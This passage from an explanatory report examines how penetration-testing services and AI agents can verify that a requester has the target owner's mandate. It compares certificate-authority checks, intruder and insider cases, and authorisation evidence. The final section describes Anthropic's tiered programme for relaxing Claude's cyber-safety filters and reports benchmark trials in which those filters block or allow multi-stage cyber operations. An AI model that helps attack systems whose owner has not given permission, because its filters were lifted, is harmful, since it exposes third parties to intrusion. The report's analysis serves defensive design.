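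Even that fails against an intruder with administrator access to the server, who can usually read the key. Fiebig and Borgolte admit that an attacker may have taken the key from a compromised system or got it while they had legitimate authority over the domain. A dismissed administrator could easily fit the second case. Some honest owners would also fail, because they lost the key, let the certificate expire, or run their site on infrastructure that doesn't preserve old keys.

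Someone who has hijacked a site's DNS can get a new certificate and offer its key as proof of a history with the site. In the 2018 hijackings, several certificates were issued only about an hour before the redirections they were used for. A service would therefore have to set a minimum age for the certificate, perhaps 60 days. This will soon become impractical because the maximum lifetime of a certificate falls from 200 days in 2026 to 47 in 2029, according to Helme's *DNS-PERSIST-01*. By then, an owner could meet a 60-day minimum only with the key of an expired certificate.

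A service can also compare the request with its own records. Fiebig and Borgolte suggest this for a certificate authority that is the only one the domain's CAA records allow. If the new request comes from a different account than the earlier ones, the authority should ask for further proof. The restriction makes sense because otherwise a competitor may hold the owner's history. Testing services face that problem with nearly every new customer. They have good reason to ask questions when a second account asks to test a domain that another customer verified last year, but their records can't show whether a first request comes from the owner or an intruder.

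An intruder who steals the earlier account passes the comparison. Barnes and colleagues warn that a thief who steals an ACME account key can also change the account's contact details and replace the key, which locks out the legitimate holder. A service that relies on account history should therefore treat a recent change of password or contact details as a break in that history.

### How long control has lasted

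A service could ask for the token to stay in place for two weeks and check it on several random days. Many of the DNS hijacks described earlier would have failed such a check, because they seem to have lasted no more than a day or two.

However, those attackers had a reason to be quick, because they were redirecting people's mail and someone might notice. A TXT record disrupts nothing and can sit among dozens of others for months. The interception at jabber.ru probably went unnoticed for months. Waiting mainly gives the owner more time to notice the intruder, so it helps little if nobody looks.

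The age of the domain is an even weaker signal. A 2004 registration date may reassure a service that the company is real, but the date is the same when the request comes from an intruder who has broken into the company's website. Age is more useful for spotting people who register a new domain to deceive others, but they own the domain they are asking to test.

A recent transfer of the domain does deserve attention. Fiebig and Borgolte propose that if someone transferred a domain within the last 72 hours, a certificate authority may regard its ownership as "insufficiently defined". It may then ask for the key of an earlier certificate, or for a domain signed with DNSSEC that also has CAA and TLSA records. (A TLSA record publishes, in the DNS, the key that a server should use.)

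After a genuine sale, the old key is poor proof of control because the seller probably has it and the buyer probably doesn't. DNS records are fairer to the buyer, but a thief who moved the domain through a stolen registrar account could set them up too. A penetration test can nearly always wait, so it would be simpler to refuse any test in the first 72 hours after a transfer and tell the previous contacts about the request. Neither rule catches an intruder who takes over the DNS account or the web server, because those takeovers don't involve a transfer.

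### Control at a higher or second point

A service can also ask for proof of control over something the intruder is less likely to have reached, such as the registrar account, which is the highest point of control over a domain name. Anyone who controls that account can pass the other checks, so the service learns almost nothing more by also asking for a file.

Asking for proof of control over the registrar account would stop intruders who have only the web root or the DNS account. It would not have stopped the Sea Turtle group, which broke into registrars. It would also stop many honest requesters, because in a large company perhaps two or three people have that login. The service shouldn't encourage them to share it, and it would be safer for one of them to approve the request from their own account.

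Control of the cloud account that runs the target machines is better evidence for a penetration test than control of the domain name or website. If the billing system runs on a rented cloud server, the service could ask the requester to attach a label to that server from inside the account. An intruder who has hijacked the domain name can redirect visitors but can't attach the label. An intruder who has broken into the marketing site can't attach it either, unless someone left the cloud password there.

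This check also fails in a relatively harmless way, because an intruder who controls the whole cloud account can already copy the billing database.

Account binding makes an existing control point harder to abuse. The internet standard RFC 8657 already lets a domain's owner specify in its CAA records which account may request certificates, and a similar record could specify which account may order penetration tests. An intruder who can rewrite the DNS could still change these records. The other main weakness is that a certificate account's key often sits on the web server, where the certificate software runs, so an intruder with administrator access may find it.

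### Telling the owner and waiting

Often the most direct way to find out whether the owner wants a test is to ask the owner. This works only over an independent channel, meaning one where control of the tested system doesn't let the requester reply as the owner or block the message.

Mail to an address at the domain is not an independent check of ownership if the intruder controls the DNS, because DNS records determine which server receives the mail. The intruder can receive the service's warning, keep it from the real owner, and reply that all is well. The same problem arises with an abandoned mail server, so Fiebig and Borgolte say that a certificate authority that finds an earlier certificate for a name must not fall back on e-mail or on DNS answers without DNSSEC.

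The company's contact page and the sign-up form also fail as sources of contact details, because an intruder on the web server can edit the page and the requester fills in the form. Better sources are an earlier contract with the company, a phone number the service found before the request, or the contact on file at the company's cloud provider. Google's notices to a site's existing owners, described above, were useful because the new owner hadn't supplied the addresses.

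Once the service has reached someone, it can either wait for an objection or require confirmation. Waiting for an objection is easier on customers, since the test goes ahead if nobody replies within, say, three days. But a contact who doesn't reply may be on holiday, have left the company, or still be trying to find out who ordered the test. Requiring confirmation is safer because an unanswered message stops the test, though a company with an outdated phone number may wait a long time.

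A channel that can only stop a test needs less protection than one that can approve it. A false objection delays the customer by a few days, whereas a false approval exposes the company to an attack. The ACME designers faced a related problem when an early draft let people recover an account through a contact channel. *On multiple CAs and contact-based recovery*, an analysis posted to the working group, found the draft's protection for this too weak but easy to strengthen. A testing service could accept an objection from almost any known contact and be much stricter about who can approve a test.

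To avoid spoiling a covert test, the service should contact senior management and not the IT staff.

### Signs of a break-in found during the work

Some evidence appears only once a test has begun. An agent working on the marketing site might find:

- an administrator account created the day before the request, which the requester can't explain;
- a hidden program that lets someone run commands on the server;
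- the token in a folder where the site's upload form stores files;
- a new certificate from an authority that the company has never used.

Any of these signals should make the agent stop and reconsider who it is working for. They don't depend on what the requester chooses to submit, although a careful intruder will try to remove them. The new certificate is especially useful because the agent can look for it in the public logs before the test starts, and an intruder can't delete it from those logs.

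But none of these signs shows that the requester is the intruder. Companies often order a test because they suspect a break-in, and badly maintained sites collect forgotten accounts and strange files over the years. In the invented example from earlier, 8,820 mandated requesters and about 47.5 intruders pass the token check. Suppose that an agent finds signs of a break-in on 5% of the mandated requesters' systems and on 60% of the systems that intruders ask it to test. If it stops every test where it finds these signs, it stops 441 mandated tests and about 28 intruders' tests, so roughly 15 of every 16 requesters it stops have a mandate.

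The agent can't tell whether the requester is the owner or the intruder, so it should pause the test, hold back its findings and have the service contact the owner over an independent channel. If the requester is honest, the company learns about the break-in. If the requester is the intruder, they don't receive a list of further weaknesses or a hint about which traces to clean up. Asking "Do you recognise this account?" in the ordinary chat is a weaker response, since an intruder will say yes.

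### What a second signal gains and costs

Suppose the service instead asks a known contact to confirm every test. In the invented example, 90% of mandated requesters and 10% of intruders pass this confirmation. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds that a request comes from an intruder fall ninefold once it passes. The service also stops or delays 882 of the 8,820 legitimate requests, or about 21 for each intruder it stops.

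Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many break-ins the stopped tests would have caused. If a test report raises an intruder's chance of breaking into the billing system from 10% to 40%, as assumed in the earlier example, the 43 or so intruders whom the confirmation stops would have caused about 13 additional break-ins. The service therefore delays about 69 honest customers for each break-in it prevents. This seems worthwhile if the delay is a phone call and two days' wait, but it is much harder to defend if the service turns all 882 customers away for good. If intruders were ten times rarer, nearly 700 honest customers would be affected for each break-in prevented.

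A service can hold up fewer mandated requests by asking for confirmation only where a mistake would be serious. Fiebig and Borgolte similarly allow certificate authorities to limit their extra checks to high-risk resources because of the burden on users. A testing service might require confirmation only for tests that go beyond the host where the token is placed. If a quarter of mandated requests are for such tests, the service holds up about 220 of them instead of 882. Intruders could avoid the confirmation by asking for a narrower test, but that test would be less useful to them.

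It is tempting to add more signals and multiply their ratios. Suppose the service also asks for the key of an earlier certificate, which 80% of mandated requesters and 20% of intruders can provide. The ratio for this signal is 4, so together with the confirmation it seems to give 9 × 4 = 36. The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, passing one check does not make passing the other more or less likely. The correct formula for the second check uses only the people who passed the first:

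combined ratio = 9 × (share of confirmed mandated requesters who have the key ÷ share of confirmed intruders who have the key)

The intruders who pass the confirmation probably have the deepest access. An intruder who can intercept a call to the company may well have also reached the server that holds the key. If 80% of confirmed intruders have the key, while the rate among all intruders is still 20%, the key doesn't help separate confirmed intruders from confirmed customers.

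| Checks passed | Mandated requesters left | Intruders left | Odds of a mandated requester rather than an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8,820 | 47.5 | 186 to 1 |
| Token and confirmation | 7,938 | 4.75 | 1,671 to 1 |
| All three, if the signals are independent | 6,350 | 0.95 | 6,685 to 1 |
| All three, if the signals are correlated as above | 6,350 | 3.8 | 1,671 to 1 |

In the correlated case, the service delays nearly 1,600 more honest customers and stops about one more intruder. The odds don't improve, because it stops the same proportion of each group. A service should therefore choose signals that fail for different reasons. A call to a finance director and a label attached from the cloud account are a better pair than two proofs that an intruder could find on the same disk.

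### Recovery after a false validation

Even a good set of signals will let some intruders through, and an intruder who passes may keep the resulting permission after the owner removes their access. In ACME, this permission is called an authorisation, and it lets an account obtain certificates for a name for some time without passing the check again.

While ACME was still a draft, its working group considered a remedy for owners of compromised servers. Each new successful validation would cancel every other account's authorisation for the same name. After cleaning up the server, an owner could pass validation once and cancel the authorisation held by the intruder's account.

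The final standard does not contain this rule. Barnes and colleagues expressly allow several accounts to hold authorisations for one name, so that different parties can manage its certificates. Only the account that holds an authorisation can deactivate it. An account that has validated all the names in a certificate can have that certificate revoked, even if another account requested it. The owner can therefore have the intruder's certificates revoked but cannot deactivate the intruder's authorisation. Until that authorisation expires, the intruder can use it to request more certificates.

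In *Account key compromise*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, GK asked how to recover from the theft of an account key. Someone replied that the working group seemed to prefer leaving the draft unchanged so that it could soon become a standard, and that the group might later add a way for a newly validated owner to disable other accounts' authorisations.

A good argument against automatic cancellation is that an intruder who is still inside could use the rule to cancel the owner's authorisation, and each side could keep cancelling the other's. The rule helps only once the owner has sole control again, which a proof-of-control check can't show.

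The problem can also arise without a break-in. In *Revoke a authorization-resource*, another thread on the forum, a user described a seller, Bob, who transfers a domain to Alice while his authorisation is still valid, and asked whether Alice could cancel Bob's authorisation. Shorter authorisations reduce the damage in such cases. A reply in *Let's Encrypt's Vulnerability As a Feature* explained that Let's Encrypt had cut the period from 90 days to 60 and hoped to reduce it towards 7.

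Suspension would work better than cancellation for a testing service. If a second account verifies a domain, the service can pause both accounts' tests and contact the owner over an independent channel. An intruder could then delay the owner's tests but couldn't run their own during the pause. The service should also be able to tell a confirmed owner which accounts have verified the domain, which tests they ran and who downloaded the reports.

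### Records that outlast an intrusion

*DNS-PERSIST-01* (Frank, 2026), a post on Let's Encrypt's blog, describes a recent change to certificate checks that again raises the question of recovery. The owner publishes a lasting TXT record that names a certificate authority and one of its accounts. When that account requests a certificate, the authority checks the record instead of issuing a new token. The owner therefore no longer needs to keep a DNS password on the machines that renew certificates, where an intruder might find it. But the record never expires by default, so protecting the account's key becomes the central concern.

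The rules for certificate authorities already permit the method. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-088v3* (2025), 26 certificate issuers voted for it and none voted against, and Cisco, Google and Mozilla also supported it. Slaughter (2025) told the voters in *VOTING PERIOD Begins* that the method maintained "equivalent security" to existing DNS methods.

Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt also supported the method. But in an exchange with Henry Birge-Lee (2025), he said a fresh token shows that whoever runs the DNS approves of an account "right now", while a lasting record shows only that they approved "at some point in the past". Birge-Lee replied that fresh tokens don't always show current approval either. An attacker with temporary access to a domain's DNS can plant a CNAME, a record that sends lookups for one name on to another, and then answer new challenges from their own DNS after losing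 access to the victim's. Birge-Lee is right, so owners recovering from a DNS break-in need to look for planted records whichever method they use.

Benjamin Kaduk had a more specific worry, that an attacker who compromises a domain's DNS might add a very long-lived record, and that deleting it might not be enough to cancel the validation. Ilari Liusvaara thought deleting it would be enough, apart from copies that other DNS servers keep for a while. Aaron Gable (2025) explained that Kaduk was concerned about reuse, because a certificate authority that has seen the record once may rely on it without checking again, at that time for up to 398 days.

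The rules for this method have since become much tighter. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026) forbids an authority to rely on a record for longer than the record's time to live, the period for which DNS servers may keep a copy. An attacker can set a long time to live, but the Forum's requirements impose an overall limit of 10 days, according to SwissSign, a Swiss certificate authority. So an owner who deletes a planted record should be rid of the authorisation within about 10 days, though certificates the intruder has already obtained stay valid until they expire or the authority revokes them.

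The owner still has to find the record. This is easier than finding an ordinary ACME authorisation, because the record must be at a name that anyone can look up. The draft allows several records at once and accepts a request if any one of them matches, so an owner who only checks that their own record is unchanged will miss one that an intruder has added. Heurich and colleagues advise owners to audit these records after any security incident that affects their DNS.

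The proposed emergency measure, deactivating the account that a record names, takes effect at once. It helps if someone has stolen the owner's account key, but not if an intruder has planted a record, because that record names the intruder's account, which the owner cannot deactivate. Helme would give the record an expiry date two weeks ahead and renew it every week. This limits how long a forgotten record stays dangerous. The weekly update would also remove a planted record if it replaced every record at that name.

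A lasting record can also help an attacker who never had a foothold. Aaron Gable (2026) discussed an attack in which a false ACME server gives the owner's software the address of the attacker's account. The owner then publishes a record that authorises the attacker. Ordinary ACME challenges prevent this by tying the answer to the owner's key, and Gable wants the lasting record to include a value that does the same.

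This question has delayed the method at Let's Encrypt, which had planned to introduce it in the second quarter of 2026. The forum thread *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline* (2026) reports that it works only in the test environment, and a later reply says deployment will wait until the working group decides whether the record should contain information computed by the owner's software. SwissSign lists the method as available from 17 August 2026 and rechecks the record every 8 days. The specification by Heurich and colleagues was still a draft in August.

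Some testing services accept lasting records, but they have less reason to do so than certificate authorities. A company may renew hundreds of certificates automatically, but it orders far fewer penetration tests, so placing a new token for each test takes little work. Requiring a fresh token and searching for planted CNAMEs would together prevent an intruder from using an old record to order another test after the owner has removed them.

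## Which signals show a mandate?

Most signals that expose an intruder fail against an insider without a mandate. A web administrator who has worked at a company for eight years can use the key of an earlier certificate, log in to the same customer account as last year, send mail from a company address, and leave a token in the DNS for as long as the service requires. No break-in has occurred, so an agent that looks for signs of one will find none.

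The administrator lacks permission to test from someone entitled to give it. Such permission leaves no trace on a web server, so a service can't find it by examining the target. The evidence has to come from the person who gave permission, or from the organisation that authorised them to give it.

### How certificate authorities check who may approve

An ordinary certificate shows only that someone controlled a domain. An extended validation (EV) certificate also names the company or other legal entity that controls the website. Before issuing one, the certificate authority must check that the entity really asked for it. In the 2015 discussion in which Saboori criticised the file check, Tim Hollebeek, then at the certificate authority Trustwave, said that someone with technical control of a crucial part of a domain could generally defeat any of the domain checks. He told anyone bothered by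 this to use EV certificates, which also prove identity.

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026), a company normally needs people in three roles, each of which has a rough equivalent in a penetration test.

| Role | Task for a certificate | Equivalent for a penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate requester | Submits the request; may be an outsider, such as a hosting company | Sets up the test and places the token |
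| Certificate approver | Approves the request with the company's express authority | Decides that the company wants this test |
| Contract signer | Signs the agreement with the certificate authority | Accepts the testing service's terms |

A proof-of-control check concerns only the requester. AWS's customer agreement roughly covers the contract signer. Neither requires anyone to act as approver.

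The certificate authority must verify the names and titles of the signer and the approver, and confirm that both represent the company. It must also verify that the company has authorised the signer to make such contracts and the approver to approve such requests. It can't stop at the title, because a real employee with an impressive title may have no authority to approve anything. The guidelines accept several kinds of evidence of authority, including:

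- a letter from the company's lawyer or accountant;
- a corporate resolution, certified by an officer such as the company secretary;
- confirmation from someone else at the company who has the authority to give it;
- a government register or reliable database that lists the person as a corporate officer or sole proprietor;
- for the signer, their own signed declaration, once the authority has verified that they work for or represent the company.

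The signer's own declaration is much weaker than the rest. The authority has to verify the approver's powers through a source other than the approver, but that source can be a contract the signer signed. One employee could therefore apparently vouch for their own authority and then appoint a colleague as approver. That may be tolerable for a certificate, but a testing service shouldn't copy it, because an insider who wrongly believes they may order tests would readily sign such a declaration.

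The rules on contact details are stricter. The authority may use a phone number, fax number, e-mail address or postal address only after matching it to one of the company's places of business. The match can come from the phone company's records, a government or tax database, a recognised independent database, or a letter from the company's lawyer or accountant. The authority must then use the number or address and get a response that would convince a reasonable person that it reaches the company. An independent database qualifies only if other industries rely on it and its provider updates it at least once a year. The authority may not use an entry if it knows that the company supplied the information and that the provider never checked it. A number that appears only on the company's own website or in the request would not qualify.

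If the authority wants the company to confirm someone's powers, it must ask someone else there. It can write to a senior officer named in one of these sources, or to the company's registered office with a request to pass the question on. It can also phone the human resources department and ask who the signer's or approver's line manager is. Asking the line manager seems especially useful for penetration tests, because a line manager usually knows what the administrator's job includes, and the administrator can't choose who answers.

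The authority may normally rely on evidence of a person's name, title and powers for 398 days, about twice as long as on a domain check, and a contract can keep a role in force until someone revokes it. For penetration tests, it would make more sense for evidence about the person to expire sooner, since people change jobs more often than companies change domains. A company that expects to make many requests can also name standing approvers in advance. The agreement must then provide for reconfirming their powers periodically and give the company a secure way to tell the authority it has withdrawn them. A similar agreement would suit a company that has its website tested every month, as long as someone tells the service when an approver leaves.

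An EV certificate is not itself evidence of a mandate to test. The approver's powers concern certificates, and the guidelines state that an EV certificate gives no assurance that the company it names is honest or safe to deal with.

### The document that certificate authorities stopped accepting

Certificate authorities once accepted a "domain authorization document" in place of a technical check. The document attested that the applicant had authority to request a certificate for a domain. It wasn't obvious what qualified, and in April 2015 Saboori asked the other members of the CA/Browser Forum what such a document was and whether a lawyer could send it.

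The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 218* (2018) withdrew this method and one other. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum bans WHOIS, Legal Opinions for Domain Validation* describes the two as legal opinions and WHOIS lookups. The ballot's stated reasons were that both methods could be completed "solely based on an applicant's own assertions", and that some authorities were using them to avoid checking control or ownership at all. Voting closed in February 2018, with 14 certificate authorities in favour, four against and four abstaining. All five browser makers that voted supported the ballot. From 1 August 2018, authorities could no longer use either method or rely on earlier checks made with them.

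Hollebeek, who had moved to DigiCert, proposed the ballot, which added a method that verifies only ownership. During the discussion, he rejected the suggestion that the ballot required proof of both ownership and control (Hollebeek, 2018, *Ballot 218 version 2*). But he insisted that an authority that chooses ownership must validate it, "or you have validated nothing at all." The new method is open only to an authority that is also the domain's registrar or belongs to the same corporate group, so it can consult the registrar's customer records.

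The problem with the old document was therefore the source of its evidence, which a better template wouldn't have fixed. Certificate authorities still accept lawyers' letters as evidence of authority for EV certificates, but they must check with the licensing body that the lawyer is real. Unless the letter carries a digital signature that establishes who wrote it, they must then confirm it with the lawyer, using the contact details the licensing body holds. They check control of the domain separately.

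The same distinction applies to AWS's manual verification, in which a customer who can't place a token explains why they are authorised to test the system. The explanation could be better evidence of a mandate than any token if someone at AWS confirms it with the owner, but without that check it has the same weakness as the document that certificate authorities abandoned.

### Letters, second approvers and phone calls

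Penetration testers show their mandate with an authorisation letter. A good one names the systems, gives the first and last day of the test, lists any forbidden actions and includes an emergency contact who can stop the work. Someone with authority over all the named systems signs it. Unlike a token, the letter shows, for example, whether the billing system is in scope and when permission ends.

Requiring a manager's signature also makes some insiders reconsider. An administrator who wants to prove a point to a dismissive manager may tick a box that says "I am authorised", but probably won't forge the manager's signature.

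An insider can easily forge an authorization letter, because they have the company's letterhead and dozens of documents with the right signature, and they can name a friend as the emergency contact. They could also take a genuine letter for the marketing site and add the billing system to it. A former employee may still have last year's letter. The service should therefore confirm the letter with the person who signed it, using contact details it found independently, and read out the systems and dates. Even a genuine letter can authorize only what the signer has the power to authorize, as the dispute over the Iowa courthouse showed.

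A service can also require a second person at the company to approve the test from their own account. This works badly if the requester chooses that person, because a colleague may approve anything as a favour. An administrator who runs the company's mail system can also create a mailbox for an imaginary head of security, or reset the password of the real one. The service therefore has to find out independently who should give the second approval, for instance by asking human resources who the requester's manager is. The insider then needs the manager to collude or to approve the request without reading it.

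Calling back on an independently found number exposes the imaginary head of security, unless the insider also runs the phone system and diverts the call. Someone else could still pose as the manager. The EV guidelines let an authority phone the company's main number and ask for an officer by name, and they treat the call as properly directed if the person who takes it claims to be that officer. The authority must still be able to verify the answer reliably. An honest manager can also say yes by mistake if "security test" sounds like a routine scan, so the caller should explain that the service will try to break into the named systems and might take them offline.

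The service may also need consent from a hosting company or the owner of shared software. If the provider has no published policy to rely on, the service should ask it directly, since an insider could forge an e-mail from the provider as easily as a letter from the boss. An accomplice at the provider could defeat this check. It could also fail in a more ordinary way, if someone on the support desk tries to help by agreeing to the test without the authority to do so. The provider's consent also doesn't show that the customer's own company wants the test.

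### What to ask on the phone

When the service phones a company to check a request, the question it asks matters a great deal. In the invented example from earlier, 8,820 requesters with a mandate and 196 insiders without one pass the token check. Suppose that 80 of these insiders want to prove a point, 80 wrongly believe they have a mandate, 20 have left the company and 16 are acting in bad faith. The service phones each company on a number it found itself. It can ask a colleague whether the requester works there, or ask a manager whether they approved an attack on the named systems this week. The pass rates are also invented.

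| Requester | Passed the token check | "Does this person work for you?" | "Did you approve this attack?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated | 8,820 | 8,379 (95%) | 7,497 (85%) |
| Insider who wants to prove a point | 80 | 76 (95%) | 8 (10%) |
| Insider who wrongly believes they have a mandate | 80 | 76 (95%) | 24 (30%) |
| Former employee | 20 | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
| Insider in bad faith | 16 | 15.2 (95%) | 1.6 (10%) |
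| All insiders without a mandate | 196 | 169.2 | 34.6 |

Before the call, the odds that a requester has a mandate rather than being one of these insiders are 45 to 1. Asking about employment raises them only to about 50 to 1, because nearly all of these insiders do work for the company. Asking about the attack raises them to about 217 to 1.

Asking about the attack also holds up more honest customers than asking only about employment, 1,323 instead of 441, because some managers can't be reached and others don't know about the test. But it stops about 161 insiders instead of 27, so the service holds up about eight honest customers for each insider it stops, instead of about 16.

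About 70% of the remaining insiders wrongly believe they have a mandate. Their managers may share the mistake. A head of IT might approve a test of the online shop without realising that the shop's software belongs to a supplier. To catch these cases, the service still has to ask who owns each system.

### Role credentials and business wallets

Phone calls are slow, so a digital credential showing the requester's position would help. One candidate is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI). An ordinary LEI is a code that identifies a company or other legal entity, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system. According to GLEIF's *Organizational Identity LEI & vLEI*, the vLEI cryptographically combines the organisation's identity, a person's identity and that person's official role.

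GLEIF revised the rules for these credentials in March 2026. Under its *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026), GLEIF-qualified organisations issue the credentials. For an official role, the issuer's representatives check the person's name and role against documents. GLEIF's *Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) gives examples of these documents.

Ubisecure's *Understanding the potential of the vLEI* gives examples of the two kinds of role credential. Official roles, such as director, chief executive and chief financial officer, come from a fixed international list. The other kind covers roles that a company defines itself, such as "contractor for".

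An official role, especially chief executive of a small company, is decent evidence that someone may order a test, but it doesn't show that they ordered this one. A role that the company defines itself could come much closer to a mandate. For example, the company could give its head of security the role "may commission penetration tests of billing.example.com until 31 December". A testing service that had agreed to recognise such a role could check the credential in seconds.

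The credential is only as reliable as the people at the company who arrange for it. The rules distinguish the representative who appoints others from those who request credentials, but GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) notes that the same person can do both. This is sensible for small companies, but it means a single insider with both roles may be able to obtain a testing role for a friend. If the company forgets to revoke a credential when its holder leaves, the former employee can still present it, just as they could still use a DNS password the company forgot to change.

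The proposed European Business Wallet would let companies prove their identity and exchange official documents electronically across the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that in June 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that would also let companies use the wallet to delegate legal authority to their representatives. At that point, talks could not start until the European Parliament adopted its own position, and EU leaders wanted a final agreement before the end of 2026.

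The EU business wallet won't help testing services soon. According to Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity*, member states would have 24 months from the law's entry into force to accept the wallets for administrative procedures, and another year for complex functions. The first deadline would therefore fall in late 2028 at the earliest. Both deadlines concern dealings with public administrations, so a private testing service might not have to accept a wallet. But a mandate should take the form of a delegation that names the person, the power and its limits, and the wallet's legal backing could make such a delegation more persuasive than a PDF.

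Many websites publish a simple machine-readable file, security.txt, that tells researchers where to report a vulnerability, and people could mistake it for permission to test. Under RFC 9116, the standard for the file, researchers should not assume that its presence grants permission or that its absence denies it. The file may link to a policy that does permit some testing, and a service can read that policy. Otherwise, security.txt provides only a contact, and that contact is not very independent, because anyone who can write to the right folder on the web server can change it.

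### One-person firms and senior insiders

These checks suit companies that have managers, a human resources department and a listed phone number, but many website owners have none of these. The EV guidelines allow one person to fill several of the three roles. For a sole trader this is right, because the owner is the person entitled to decide. If a government register lists a proprietor, the service only has to establish that the requester is that person. Requiring a second approver would add little, since the owner would have to ask an employee or a friend.

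A firm with an owner and one IT specialist is a harder case, because the owner is entitled to give permission but may approve whatever the specialist suggests. The owner's approval is still a real decision if the service has explained the risks in plain words.

Volunteers who maintain free software alone are the hardest to accommodate. Under the EV guidelines, a business qualifies only if it has filed forms with a registration agency, so a project with no legal entity would not qualify. Such a project has no registered office or human resources department, and its domain may belong to a founder who left years ago. A service that required a second approver would shut out people who badly need help with security. The service could instead accept a long public record of work on the project and limit the test to the project's own website. It could also run the software on its own machines and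 attack that copy, which avoids the question of who owns the server.

A senior insider acting in bad faith can pass nearly every check without faking anything. Suppose a company's finance director orders a test of the payroll system because he wants to sell the data. The register lists him as a director, his signature is real, and a call to the main number reaches him. He lacks a mandate because the company doesn't want him to do this, but an outsider could reasonably believe he has one.

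A service can't see an officer's motive for ordering a test, but it can limit what he gains from it. It could require a second officer's approval for tests that reach sensitive systems, and send the report to both that officer and a shared security team. It could also let the officers decide who may download the evidence, which often includes samples of real data. Two officers who collude would defeat these measures, but they could probably get the payroll data without the service.

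The table shows whether each signal would expose the four kinds of insider.

| Signal | Wants to prove a point | Wrongly believes they have a mandate | Has left the company | Acts in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, company account or long tenure | No | No | Only if the company has closed their access | No |
| Asking the requester who approved the test | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
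| Asking the requester who owns each system | Rarely | Often | Rarely | No |
| Letter that nobody confirms with the signer | Often, as they would have to forge it | Only if they have to find a signer | Only if the letter has expired | No |
| Second approver chosen by the requester | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually, unless a friend still works there | No |
| Call asking whether the person works there | No | No | Usually | No |
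| Call asking a manager about this test | Usually | If the manager knows who owns the systems | Usually | Usually, unless the manager colludes or someone poses as them |
| Consent from hosts and suppliers | Only for systems the company doesn't own | Yes, for systems the company doesn't own | Rarely | Only for systems the company doesn't own |
| Credential for an official role | Yes, unless they hold such a role | Yes, unless they hold such a role | Only if the issuer has revoked it | Not if they are a senior officer |
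| Credential for commissioning this test | Usually | Usually | Only if it has expired or the issuer has revoked it | Not if they can arrange their own |

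## What do AI companies and AI agents check today?

The leading AI companies mostly check who the requester is, while testing services such as AWS's mostly check who controls the target. Neither checks directly for a mandate, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now asks some customers to confirm that they will have one for each test.

The AI companies' checks matter because their models by default refuse much of the work in a penetration test. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run programmes that relax these restrictions for approved customers.

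### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Automated filters normally stop Claude from helping with work that an attacker could also use, such as writing a working exploit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how security professionals can get these filters relaxed.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration tests, but only organisations can apply. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this tier also includes the members of an earlier scheme that gave selected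 organisations its strongest cybersecurity model.

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For the two higher tiers, it must attest that it runs background checks on staff, uses sign-in methods that resist phishing and controls the devices its testers use. These measures make it harder for an intruder to use a stolen login. They might also keep out some malicious insiders, since a background check could have revealed the Akhter brothers' earlier convictions.

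For Red Team Access, the remaining evidence depends on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence about the applicant | Confirmation that each test is authorised |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | A security programme, a named team and evidence of skill, such as certifications | Required |
| Government red team | A named team and the same kinds of evidence of skill | Required |
| Testing firm | One credential in the firm's name, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw | Not listed |
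| Smaller testing firm | A year's registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent work sample or client reference | Not listed |

In-house and government teams must confirm that "someone with authority over the systems" has authorised each test in advance. This comes close to requiring a mandate. It states the requirement better than any of the testing services' statements about ownership, because it refers to a particular test and a person entitled to approve it.

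However, the applicant gives this confirmation when applying, before most of the tests exist. It is a promise about how the team works and does not identify who will approve a later test, such as one of the billing system. Like the contract signer's declaration for an EV certificate, it is also the applicant's own word.

The list for testing firms doesn't include the confirmation, although these firms attack other people's systems for a living. Anthropic deals with this partly through a separate approval for client work. The firm has to explain how its service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer has to sign off. Anthropic learns a lot about the firm this way, but not whether a particular client has agreed to a test. For most of their work, accredited firms probably get a mandate through their own procedures, because they agree rules of engagement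 with each client. Anthropic therefore relies on the firm to check mandates, just as AWS relies on its customers.

The procedure includes one proof-of-control check. A customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider must run a command, or create a role in their cloud account, to show that they administer it. This proves control of the account where Claude will run, but the systems Claude will attack may be elsewhere. Anthropic describes no check of individual targets.

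Approval covers far more than a single test. Red Team Access allows an organisation up to 75 users. If each tested 20 different systems a year, one approval would cover 1,500 systems a year, each of which needs its owner's permission.

### What approval unlocks

Anthropic tested the tiers with its model Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations that take several stages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards, or 50 trials per set:

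- With no access to the programme, the filters blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 trials, or 68%.

The model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That isn't a whole number of trials out of 50, so it must come from a different number of trials or a different way of scoring. Even so, it suggests that the Red Team tier's filters made almost no difference on these challenges.

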